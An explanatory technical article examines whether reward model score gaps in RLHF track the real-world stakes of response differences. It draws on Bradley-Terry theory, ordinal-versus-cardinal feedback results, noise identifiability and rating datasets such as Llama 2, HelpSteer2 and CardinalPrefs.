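# Whether reward model score differences track the stakes of response differences

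## Reward models, score gaps and what is meant by stakes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to an AI assistant's possible response to a prompt. Developers train it on records of which responses people preferred, then use its scores to train the assistant or to pick the best of several candidate responses. Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

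The score gap is the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt. Its sign shows which response the model ranks higher. Its size might measure how many people prefer the higher-scoring response, how strongly they prefer it, or how much depends on which response the user gets.

The last of these matters because the questions assistants answer differ greatly in their consequences. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a slip in a practice algebra problem, which someone can usually correct with little harm, to an incorrect medication dosage, which may cause an overdose or delay urgent treatment. The practical impact of errors depends on both their frequency and the harm each one causes, and an error count measures only frequency.

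### How developers make a reward model

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the system trained on the network's predictions, so a person didn't have to judge every move.

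With language models, raters compare pieces of text instead of clips. Lambert (2026) describes the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model that can already follow instructions writes two responses to the same prompt, such as a question about getting red wine out of a cotton shirt. A rater reads both and picks one. The dataset records the prompt and both responses, with the rater's pick labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the response was judged better than the other one, so both may give wrong advice about removing the stain.

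Many rating interfaces ask raters how much better one response is than the other. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale does the same without allowing ties. According to Lambert, common practice is to reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected, so training doesn't distinguish a strong preference from a slight one. Meta kept some of this information when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a wider score gap for pairs that raters had placed further apart. It dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

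The reward model itself usually starts life as a language model. The developer removes the part that predicts the next word and attaches a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the whole text, prompt and response together, into one number. Training then adjusts the network so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. (Some developers instead prompt a language model to compare two responses and write out a verdict, which they call a generative reward model. Such a verdict need not come with a score gap at all.)

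### From score gaps to probabilities

"Score above" needs a precise meaning, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that one item beats another with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B becomes

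P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

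Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A, and let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss over the 100 choices is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The gap that minimises the loss is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column is the loss on a single pair where the rater chose the higher-scoring response.

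| Score gap | Odds | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 4.60 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 6.91 | 999 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The same rise in agreement adds more to the score gap when agreement is already near 100%. Moving from 50% to 60% agreement adds 0.41 to the gap, while moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Training also does less to widen a gap as the gap grows. Roitman (2026) points out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that each pair's gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(d), where d is the gap. This weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.01 when the gap is 4.6.

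Christiano and colleagues compare predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, which corresponds to a reward score gap of about 2.3.

Only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the preference probabilities or the loss, and since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant could vary from prompt to prompt. A legal answer that scores 8 is therefore not necessarily better than a cooking answer that scores 3. Roitman calls a score a preference or utility signal whose absolute value has no probabilistic meaning, so it is not the probability that a response is correct.

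The formula is an idealisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it does not allow for ties and that it reduces every quality of a response, such as safety and helpfulness, to one number. It also ignores careless clicks. Christiano and colleagues counted ties as half a vote for each side and accounted for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With this second correction, the predicted agreement can never exceed 95%, however wide the score gap.

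Most datasets also contain a single rater's choice for each pair, not the share of people who prefer A (60 out of 100, say). The network has to estimate that share from choices on similar pairs. It is well calibrated to the extent that the probabilities implied by its score gaps match how often people actually choose each response.

### Agreement, strength and stakes

A Bradley-Terry score gap is constructed to estimate preference probability, which is the share of raters, or of repeated choices by one rater, that favours one response over the other. People often take a large gap to mean that one response is far better, which could mean two things besides a high preference probability.

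Preference strength is how much better a rater finds one response than another, as distinct from how many raters agree. Stakes are how much better or worse things go, for the user or for others, depending on which of the two responses the user gets. A rater may have no idea of the stakes, since they depend on what happens afterwards.

The three can differ in ordinary cases. For example, two recipes might be identical except that one has "tomatos" in the first line. Nearly everyone would pick the one without the typo, so agreement would be close to 99% and the score gap should be about 4.6. But hardly anyone would care much about the typo, and the dish would turn out the same with either recipe.

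Suppose raters compare two poems for a retirement card, one rhymed and jokey, the other plain and sincere. Half love the first and wince at the second, and the other half feel the reverse. Every rater has a strong preference, but agreement is 50%, so the score gap should be zero.

In the third case, the worrying one, two responses tell a parent how much of a medicine to give a small child, and one has a misplaced decimal point that makes the dose ten times too high. Few raters know the right dose, so most judge by clarity and tone, and perhaps 55% choose the correct answer. That gives a score gap of 0.2, less than a twentieth of the gap for the misspelled tomatoes, where almost nothing was at stake. If the wrong answer reads a little more smoothly, most raters may prefer it, which would also give the gap the wrong sign.

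Score gaps can fail to reflect stakes even when raters make no mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe one pair in which a response has an obvious spelling error and another in which a response gives dangerously incorrect medical advice. If raters spot both faults every time, agreement is near 100% for each pair, and the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. The raters were asked only which response was better, so their answers don't record how much better it was.

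Ordinal feedback records only which response is better. Cardinal feedback also records by how much, on a scale that is comparable across prompts, so that an improvement of 5 is worth five improvements of 1. A five-star rating is not necessarily cardinal, because five stars may not be five times as good as one. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate what ordinal feedback leaves out with an example of two assistants and three prompts. Assistant A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Assistant B does slightly better on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A's improvement is worth 100 units and B's total only 0.4. Ordinal comparisons alone may not contain enough information to distinguish A's large improvement from B's small ones.

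Philosophers who study how practical stakes bear on knowledge have met a similar problem. Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, imagines two people who each choose between two boxes, one of which holds money. The first person could win £1 and the second £1,000. He measures stakes by the loss from wrongly acting on a belief divided by the gain from rightly acting on it. For the belief that the money is in box A, this ratio is 1 to 1 for both people, so each should pick box A once its chance of holding the money exceeds one half, even though the amounts differ a thousandfold. Russell concedes that it is more natural to say that more is at stake in the second case. Rater agreement doesn't measure this difference either, because a panel given the same clues would divide in the same way over both pairs of boxes.

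### Whose stakes, and stakes of what

Stakes can fall on the user, on third parties or on the developer, and the same response can be good for one of them and bad for another. In the dosage example, the person at risk is the child rather than the user. If an assistant helps someone write an angry post that includes a neighbour's home address, the post may seriously harm the neighbour without harming the user. A tasteless joke about a public figure may do little harm to anyone except the developer, which may get bad press.

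OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, lists preventing serious harm to users or others as one goal and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as another. These goals can conflict. Refusing to discuss a child's medicine at all might reduce the company's legal risk but leave the parent without guidance. Raters usually follow a developer's instructions, so their choices may reflect a mix of these concerns. Whitfill and Slocum say they prefer to treat the preferences in their analysis as the developer's. A finding that score gaps grow with stakes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose stakes are meant.

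A second confusion is between the stakes of a prompt and the stakes of the difference between two responses to it. If someone writes that they have crushing chest pain, the stakes of the prompt are high. But if both responses say to call an ambulance immediately and differ only in warmth, it matters very little which one the person receives. Conversely, the difference between two responses to a trivial-sounding question about cleaning a bathtub is high-stakes if one of them recommends mixing bleach with an acidic descaler, which gives off chlorine gas.

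Baumann, in *What's a(t) stake?* (2024), makes much the same distinction between event-stakes, which concern how much it matters what happens, and action-stakes, which concern how much it matters which act a person chooses. In an example he adapts from other philosophers, two envelopes contain the same sum, either $1 or $1,000. It matters a good deal which sum they contain, but not at all which envelope one takes. Score gaps compare two responses to the same prompt, so the relevant stakes are action-stakes, and a pair of responses does not become high-stakes just because its prompt is about medicine or law.

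Baumann also multiplies the difference in outcomes by a probability when he measures event-stakes, and the same adjustment makes sense for responses. An error that would do 1,000 units of harm, but that only one user in a hundred would act on, has the same expected stakes as an error that does 10 units of harm to everyone who reads it. Similarly, recommending ten times the correct dose of a drug has lower expected stakes if any pharmacist would catch the error than if a parent would measure out the dose alone.

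### What it would mean for gaps to track stakes

Gaps track stakes in the loosest sense if pairs with more at stake tend to have wider gaps in favor of the better response. A reward model could meet this definition without representing consequences at all. Raters may agree more often when one response is plainly dangerous, and greater agreement widens the gap. Serious errors may also come with visible differences in length, tone or formatting that the model has learned to score.

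The more informative property is stakes-sensitivity, the degree to which score gaps grow with stakes when rater agreement and surface features are held fixed. One could test for it by comparing the score gap for the misspelled recipe with the gap for a dangerous dose that raters reliably notice. If 99% of raters agree on each pair, and the two responses look about as similar in one pair as in the other, a stakes-sensitive model should give the dangerous dose the wider gap. A stricter standard would also require gaps to be proportional to stakes, so that ten times the stakes meant ten times the gap. Proportionality matters when training improves responses to one prompt but worsens responses to another.

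This property is hard to reconcile with the way reward models are trained. If the gaps match rater agreement exactly on every pair, both of these gaps are 4.6 and the model has no stakes-sensitivity. Doubling the gap on the dosage pair to 9.2 would imply that 99.99% of raters prefer the safe answer, when 99% do. The wider gap would be an error in predicting what raters choose, and training on the Bradley-Terry loss would reduce it.

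## What comparisons between responses can reveal about stakes

Changing the training loss or using a larger network would not make score gaps follow stakes if the raters' comparisons carry no information about stakes. How much information they carry depends on whether a rater's choice between two responses is certain or partly random.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum treat a language model as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. They assume the developer has preferences over whole models, and they derive preferences over responses from these. Response A is better than response B if switching a model's answer from B to A, and changing nothing else, always makes the model better.

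The dataset contains prompts, pairs of responses and a label for the better response in each pair. Training can only reach models fairly close to the pretrained one, so the algorithm has to choose from a limited set. According to the theorem, every algorithm that uses only such a dataset, however large, fails to pick the best available model for at least one combination of preferences and available models.

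Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose a user requests a child's dose of a medicine in one prompt and a cover letter in the other. A careful model gives the better dose, and a stylish model writes the better letter. Two developers agree on which dose and which letter are better, but they give the prompts different weights.

| Developer | Value of the better dose | Value of the better letter | Preferred model |
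|---|---|---|---|
| Puts safety first | 100 | 1 | Careful |
| Puts style first | 1 | 100 | Stylish |

Both developers would label every pair of responses the same way, so their datasets would be identical. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model, which is wrong for one of the developers. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would label those identically too. Choosing a model at random wouldn't help either, since the choice would be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

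This is a worst-case result. An algorithm that assumed medical prompts matter more than cover letters would suit most real developers, but that assumption could not come from the comparisons. If one available model gives the better response to every prompt, ordinal data are enough to find it.

Trade-offs between prompts do seem to arise in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. (A higher loss on an example doesn't necessarily mean that the model now answers that prompt worse.)

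*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to analyse such results by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. Functions in the same group cannot be distinguished with any amount of that data, but this is harmless if they all lead to the same outcome in the intended use. Here the safety-first and style-first rewards belong to the same group but lead to different models.

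### Why gaps are the meaningful quantity

Whitfill and Slocum also prove how much freedom remains in the reward if someone does know the developer's preferences over models. Two reward functions represent the same preferences exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, a is a positive number that is the same for all prompts, and b(x) is a constant that can vary from prompt to prompt.

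The constant b(x) doesn't affect which model is best, because every model has to answer every prompt. Doubling the rewards on all prompts doesn't affect it either. But doubling the rewards only on prompts for cover letters would make those prompts count twice as much, which might change which model is best.

The ratio of two score gaps is therefore meaningful across prompts, even though the level of a score is not. The constant b(x) cancels when one subtracts two scores for the same prompt, and a cancels when one divides one gap by another. If the gap for the dose is 100 times the gap for the letter under one reward function, it is 100 times as large under every other reward function that represents the same preferences. A developer would need this ratio to compare stakes across prompts. Ordinal labels do not determine it, because one can stretch or shrink the gaps on each prompt separately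 without contradicting any label.

### Inferring size from choice frequencies

The theorem assumes that asking for the label of a pair again would give the same answer. Real raters are less consistent, and the Bradley-Terry model uses their inconsistency to estimate score gaps. If people pick A over B 99% of the time and C over D only 60% of the time, it assigns the first pair a wider gap. The theorem doesn't rule out inferring the size of a gap from consistency, but whether the inference is good depends on why people are inconsistent.

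A standard derivation, which Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the idea that a rater forms a slightly wrong impression of each response:

U(A) = r(A) + q·ε(A) and U(B) = r(B) + q·ε(B).

Here r is the response's utility, or how much the rater really values it, and q is the size of the noise on that prompt. The errors ε(A) and ε(B) are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The rater picks A when U(A) exceeds U(B), which happens when ε(B) < ε(A) + z, where z = (r(A) − r(B)) / q.

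A Gumbel variable falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Averaging over the possible values of ε(A), and writing w for e^(−ε(A)), gives

P(A preferred to B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−w(1 + e^(−z))) dw = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = σ(z).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with z as the score gap, so the gap is a utility difference divided by the noise. Khorasani and colleagues note that multiplying the utility difference and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A gap of 2 could come from a utility difference of 2 with noise of 1, or from a difference of 200 with noise of 100.

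The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that q is 1 everywhere. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) generalizes this model by letting the noise vary with the rater and the context. If the noise varies from prompt to prompt in an unknown way, choice frequencies determine utilities only up to a separate scale for each prompt.

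| What is known | What remains undetermined | Can gaps be compared across prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better on each prompt | Everything except the order of responses on each prompt | No |
| Choice frequencies, with unknown noise that varies by prompt | A scale and a constant for each prompt | No |
| Choice frequencies, with the same logistic noise on every prompt | One common scale, and a constant for each prompt | Yes |
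| Preferences over whole models | One common scale, and a constant for each prompt | Yes |

The logistic curve is an assumption too. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if the curve linking utility differences to choice probabilities is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even with only two candidate curves. (The policy is the language model that the developer is training.)

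In an example adapted from theirs, raters compare a best, a middle and a worst response. They prefer the best to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. On the logistic curve, these probabilities correspond to score gaps of 0.85, 1.39 and 2.23, which put the middle response 62% of the way from worst to best. Another curve might assign the same probabilities to gaps of 2, 3 and 5, which would put it 60% of the way up. One policy might always give the middle response, while another gives the best response 61% of the time and the worst one otherwise. The first policy has the higher average score on the logistic curve, and the second has the higher average on the other curve, although both curves fit the data perfectly.

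Economists have long had the same problem. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that without assumptions about noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even their order. Someone who usually picks x over y may still value y more, if the noise often tips the choice slightly towards x and occasionally heavily towards y. The paper cites an analysis of choices under risk in which the data favored alternatives to expected utility theory when the noise was assumed to be constant, but not when it was allowed to vary.

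Response times can replace some of these assumptions, because people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better to them. A fast choice is evidence of a strong preference, but the rater may still be wrong about what is at stake.

### Noticing an error and caring about it

The noise term covers everything that makes raters inconsistent, including how hard it is to tell the responses apart. A score gap can therefore be large either because raters care a lot about a difference or because the difference is easy to notice.

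Whitfill and Slocum give the example of a spelling fix and a correction to dangerous medical advice. If 99% of raters prefer the better response in each pair, both score gaps are 4.6. Suppose the spelling fix is really worth 1 and the medical correction 1,000. The noise would then have to be about 0.22 on the spelling pair and 218 on the medical pair to produce the same 99% preference rate. A model that assumes equal noise assigns the two improvements the same value.

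One can also describe raters' mistakes without mentioning utility. Suppose a share n of raters notice an error and always pick the response without it, while everyone else guesses. The better response then wins with probability (1 + n)/2, so the score gap is ln((1 + n)/(1 − n)).

| Difference between the responses | Raters who notice | Raters who prefer the better response | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
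| Obvious spelling error | 98% | 99% | 4.60 |
| Obviously dangerous medical advice | 98% | 99% | 4.60 |
| Wrong dose, fairly easy to spot | 55% | 77.5% | 1.24 |
| Wrong dose, hard to spot | 10% | 55% | 0.20 |

The formula has no term for the harm each error would do. If pharmacists replaced the raters, the gap for the hard-to-spot dose might rise from 0.20 to 4.60, even though the danger to the patient would be the same.

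Raters may read more carefully when a prompt looks serious. More of them would then notice errors in medical answers, and score gaps would tend to be wider where more is at stake. But a rater who doesn't know the right dose can't learn it by reading carefully, and once nearly everyone notices an error, extra care can't widen the gap much.

### One comparison per pair

These calculations assume that someone knows how often raters prefer each response, but most datasets record only one choice per pair.

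Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues explain in *ResponseRank* (2025) that if a reward model could fit each pair separately, training would push every score gap towards infinity, because a wider gap always lowers the loss on a pair with one label. In practice, they note, the network gives similar scores to similar responses, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps. So the size of a gap depends on which pairs the network treats as similar. A pair in which one answer contains a dangerous dosage error might get a narrow gap because it resembles hundreds of pairs of medical answers that differed only in tone.

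Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless argue that ordinary Bradley-Terry training picks up some information about preference strength. They trained reward models on choices simulated from known utilities. The models' predicted utility differences correlated with the true differences in every type of dataset, including one in which the simulated choices had no noise.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the theorem allows utilities to take any values, while the simulated utilities came from a fixed function of each item's attributes. With that structure, ordinal choices can be evidence of how much better one item is than another. For example, a shopper's choices among phones with different prices and battery lives reveal roughly what an extra hour of battery is worth to them.

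Comparisons between responses could reveal how much different faults matter. If one answer to a medical question gives the right dose but has three typos, and another gives the wrong dose with no typos, a rater has to weigh the dose against the typos. Enough pairs like this would show that a wrong dose is worse than three typos, or ten, provided raters notice the wrong dose. Applying the result to other prompts assumes that a fault counts equally wherever it appears, but taking ten times the recommended dose of vitamin C is not as bad as taking ten times the recommended dose of morphine.

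Kaufmann and colleagues add that learned utilities can be meaningfully compared only where the training data connect them. If raters only compare poems with poems and programs with programs, nothing in the data links the utility of a poem to that of a program.

Ratings of preference strength could in principle help separate utility from noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in one version of their model, known strength margins can determine a prompt's noise level, but only if the prompt has at least two suitable comparisons. Most prompts in their training data have a single pair of responses, so they estimate the noise from features that prompts share. They warn that this estimate may reflect unclear instructions, difficult tasks or errors by the models they used to make it.

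### When gaps would equal utility differences

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives exact conditions for comparison data to fit a Bradley-Terry model. One consequence is that odds must multiply. If the odds are 3 to 1 that raters prefer A to B, and 2 to 1 that they prefer B to C, the odds that they prefer A to C must be 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Otherwise, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

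If the data satisfy the conditions and the reward model is flexible enough, training on unlimited data recovers the correct preference probabilities. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit it can, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

Even a perfect fit is not evidence that the scores measure utility. With only two responses per prompt, there are no odds to multiply across pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model can fit the spelling and medical pairs exactly while giving both a score gap of 4.6.

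Pukdee and colleagues also show that data fit the model whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. A response's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the good generator is to produce it than the bad one. If a developer took every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model, the score gap between two responses would measure how much more one resembles the strong model's work than the other does, and would not depend on any rater's utility.

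For score gaps to equal utility differences, up to one common scale, all of the following would have to be true:

- Raters compare responses by utility plus noise, and the noise produces the logistic curve.
- The noise is the same size on every prompt and for every rater.
- Raters share the same utilities.
- The reward model has learned the choice frequencies accurately, although it saw most pairs only once.

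Constant noise is probably the least realistic of these assumptions, since some errors are much easier to spot than others. Even if all four assumptions held, the gaps would measure stakes only if raters' utilities reflected the actual consequences of each response.

### When users want different things

Suppose the noise is constant and its size is known, but users disagree. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which each annotator has their own utilities and the developer trains one reward model on everyone's choices.

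Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this pooling can reduce average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers A to B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where β measures how sharply choices respond to utility. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

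The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as preferences get stronger. Suppose β is 4.6, so someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. Two responses give the same cookie recipe, but only one warns that the cookies contain nuts. People with a nut allergy value the version with the warning at 1 and the plain version at 0. Everyone else finds the warning mildly annoying and values the plain version at 0.1 and the version with the warning at 0, so they pick the plain version 61% of the time.

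If 18.7% of users are allergic, the two versions win equally often and the score gap is zero, but the warning version's average utility is 0.187, more than twice the plain version's 0.081. If 15% are allergic, the warning version wins only 48% of the time, so the plain version scores higher even though the warning version is still better on average (0.15 against 0.085). The allergic users' preference is ten times as strong as the other users', but their choices are only about four times as far from 50%.

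Gölz and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 4.6, D is about 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time, achieves this bound. RLHF does worse. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so the same results apply to it.

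| Method and setting | Worst-case distortion | With β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D | At least 2.34 |
| NLHF | D | 2.34 |
| RLHF, with no limit on how far the policy can move from the original model | More than D, at most D² | Between 2.34 and 5.50 |
| RLHF, with such a limit | Grows at least exponentially with β | No single figure |
| RLHF, with such a limit and certain non-independent choices of pairs to compare | Unlimited | Unlimited |

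The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the original model. Suppose most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rest poorly, so it may misorder two other responses that the data rarely compare directly. If it does, and training can't move the policy far enough to give the rare response often, the policy usually has to give one of the two misordered responses instead.

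A developer could recover some of the lost information by asking each user about the same pair several times. An allergic user who picks the warning 99% of the time reveals a gap of 4.6 in its favor, and each of the other users reveals a gap of 0.46 against it. If 15% of users are allergic, the average gap is 0.30 in favor of the warning, which is the right sign.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows how many repeated pairwise comparisons it takes to rank language models by average utility across users and tasks. The number of repeats grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models, and no algorithm can improve on this. One of the paper's algorithms varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

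Existing datasets rarely contain repeats. Aiyer and Shao mention a 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of AI responses. It had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their results also assume that β is known and the same for every user and task. If raters spot a typo and a wrong dose equally reliably, repeating the questions will give both errors the same gap. The repeats must also be independent, but someone who remembers their previous answer may just give it again.

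### Whether there is a true size to recover

All of this assumes that responses have utilities for a reward model to recover. Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt this in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that if developers observe only pairwise comparisons, it isn't clear that there is any meaningful numerical reward beyond the ordering of responses, and they call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct".

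They measure performance by win-rate instead, which is how often a policy's response beats one from a reference model, with ties counting as half. Their measure of a reward model's error depends only on how the model orders pairs, so stretching or shrinking the scores doesn't change it. They prove that a small error of this kind doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward, and they treat this as a reason to study win-rate. If stakes are real, the result also means that a reward model can order nearly all pairs correctly and still get the highest-stakes pairs wrong.

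Win-rate is much easier to measure than utility, but averaging it over prompts still involves an assumption about size, because every win counts equally. In Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt example, the assistant that avoids a critical medical error loses two to one. Sriraman and Block mostly analyse a single prompt, where this problem doesn't arise, and remark that one can average over prompts at the end.

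Whitfill and Slocum's framework offers a reply. Suppose a developer's preferences over models satisfy four conditions from the theory of choice under uncertainty:

- **Completeness:** the developer can compare any two models.
- **Transitivity:** if model A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be worth taking.
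- **Independence:** mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

There must then be a reward function such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher expected reward, which is the sum of each response's reward times the probability that the model gives it. These rewards are implicit in how the developer would choose between models, even if the developer has never assigned numbers to responses.

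For instance, suppose one policy always gives the right dose of a medicine but makes a spelling mistake in a cover letter. Another spells everything correctly but gives a dangerous dose with probability p. If the developer is indifferent between them when p is 1 in 1,000, then the reward gap for the dose is 1,000 times the gap for the spelling mistake. The developer only has to say which policy they prefer, not how much better it is. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't provide this information, because they never trade quality on one prompt for quality on another.

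These gaps also reflect how often each prompt comes up. If people ask for cover letters 100 times as often as about the medicine, and the developer accounts for this, the same answer implies that the wrong dose is 100,000 times as bad as the spelling mistake each time it happens. The stakes of a single response can be found by dividing out the frequency of its prompt.

The reply makes a convincing case that such numbers can exist, but Sriraman and Block are right that the usual training data don't contain them. The reply also depends on the four conditions. A developer who would refuse any chance of a fatal dose, however small, no matter how many better cover letters they got in return, violates continuity, so no finite number describes how much worse they consider the dose. Completeness is also demanding. Whitfill and Slocum say that preferences over whole models are difficult and expensive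 to measure, and that a labeler might need weeks to decide whether they prefer GPT-4o or Grok 3.

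## What people report when asked how much better a response is

Choices between responses contain little information about how much better one response is, so some developers ask raters directly. Raters may answer in words, on a numerical scale or in dollars. The wording matters a great deal, because "significantly better" could describe a clearer layout or a lower risk of poisoning.

### Verbal scales and ratings

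In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that raters wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model and picked one. The raters then labeled their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label covers both a rater who thinks two recipes are equally good and a rater who sees two different doses of a medicine and has no idea which is right.

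Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and for safety under separate guidelines. In the safety comparisons, raters also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of these pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. This label comes closer to measuring stakes than the strength label does, because it concerns harm and can cover harm to third parties. But the label is binary, so it can't distinguish a slightly harmful response from a catastrophic one.

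Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset has two measures of strength for the same pairs. Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They then said which response was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, include the guidelines for these strength labels, which come to roughly this:

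| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | Both responses are equally correct and follow instructions equally well, and the difference is minor or a matter of taste |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate, or both have faults and one has fewer |
| Much better | Only one response is correct, only one follows the instructions, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting |
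| Neither is valid | Neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer |

These definitions don't refer to consequences. "Much better" is the highest rating, and it applies both when only one response gives the right date for a minor battle and when only one gives the right dose for a child. In the guidelines' example of "much better", the user wanted a list with lower-case letters as markers. The annotator first criticized the losing response for using capitals, and only then for getting facts about respiration wrong.

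The example for "neither is valid" is a question about the time in Singapore, which both responses get wrong. Wang and colleagues excluded "neither is valid" judgments from the data. The same rule would exclude a comparison between two wrong doses, one double and the other ten times the correct amount, even though a lot is at stake.

In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, four raters compare each pair. Each rater either says that one response is significantly or slightly better or declares a tie. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two of the four raters have a graduate degree in a relevant field, and all four also give separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

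### Willingness to pay

None of these scales is cardinal. HelpSteer2 codes "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3, but nothing in the guidelines implies that "much better" is three times as large a difference as "slightly better". Whitfill and Slocum use money instead and assume that $5 is worth five times as much to a labeler as $1.

The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 judgments by five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The labelers ranked the better response first and entered how much they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The instructions defined this amount as "the maximum you would be happy with spending to get the preferred response". For some items, labelers instead gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers estimated that naming an amount made each item take 6–10% longer.

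Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's values by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. This corrects for labelers who are richer or more generous with hypothetical money. The correction relies on the assumption that every labeler saw pairs of similar importance. Suppose one labeler saw only medical answers, with a standard deviation of $20, and another saw only poems, with a standard deviation of $1. Then a $20 medical correction and a $1 improvement to a poem would both have a value of 1. Assigning pairs to labelers at random would largely prevent this.

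To show that the amounts are meaningful, Whitfill and Slocum give two examples, one drawn at random from the high-value judgments and one from the low-value judgments. In the high-value example (6.34), the question is about common data structures. One response lists several, and the other is only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The low-value example (0.13) compares two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of which is more formal and informative.

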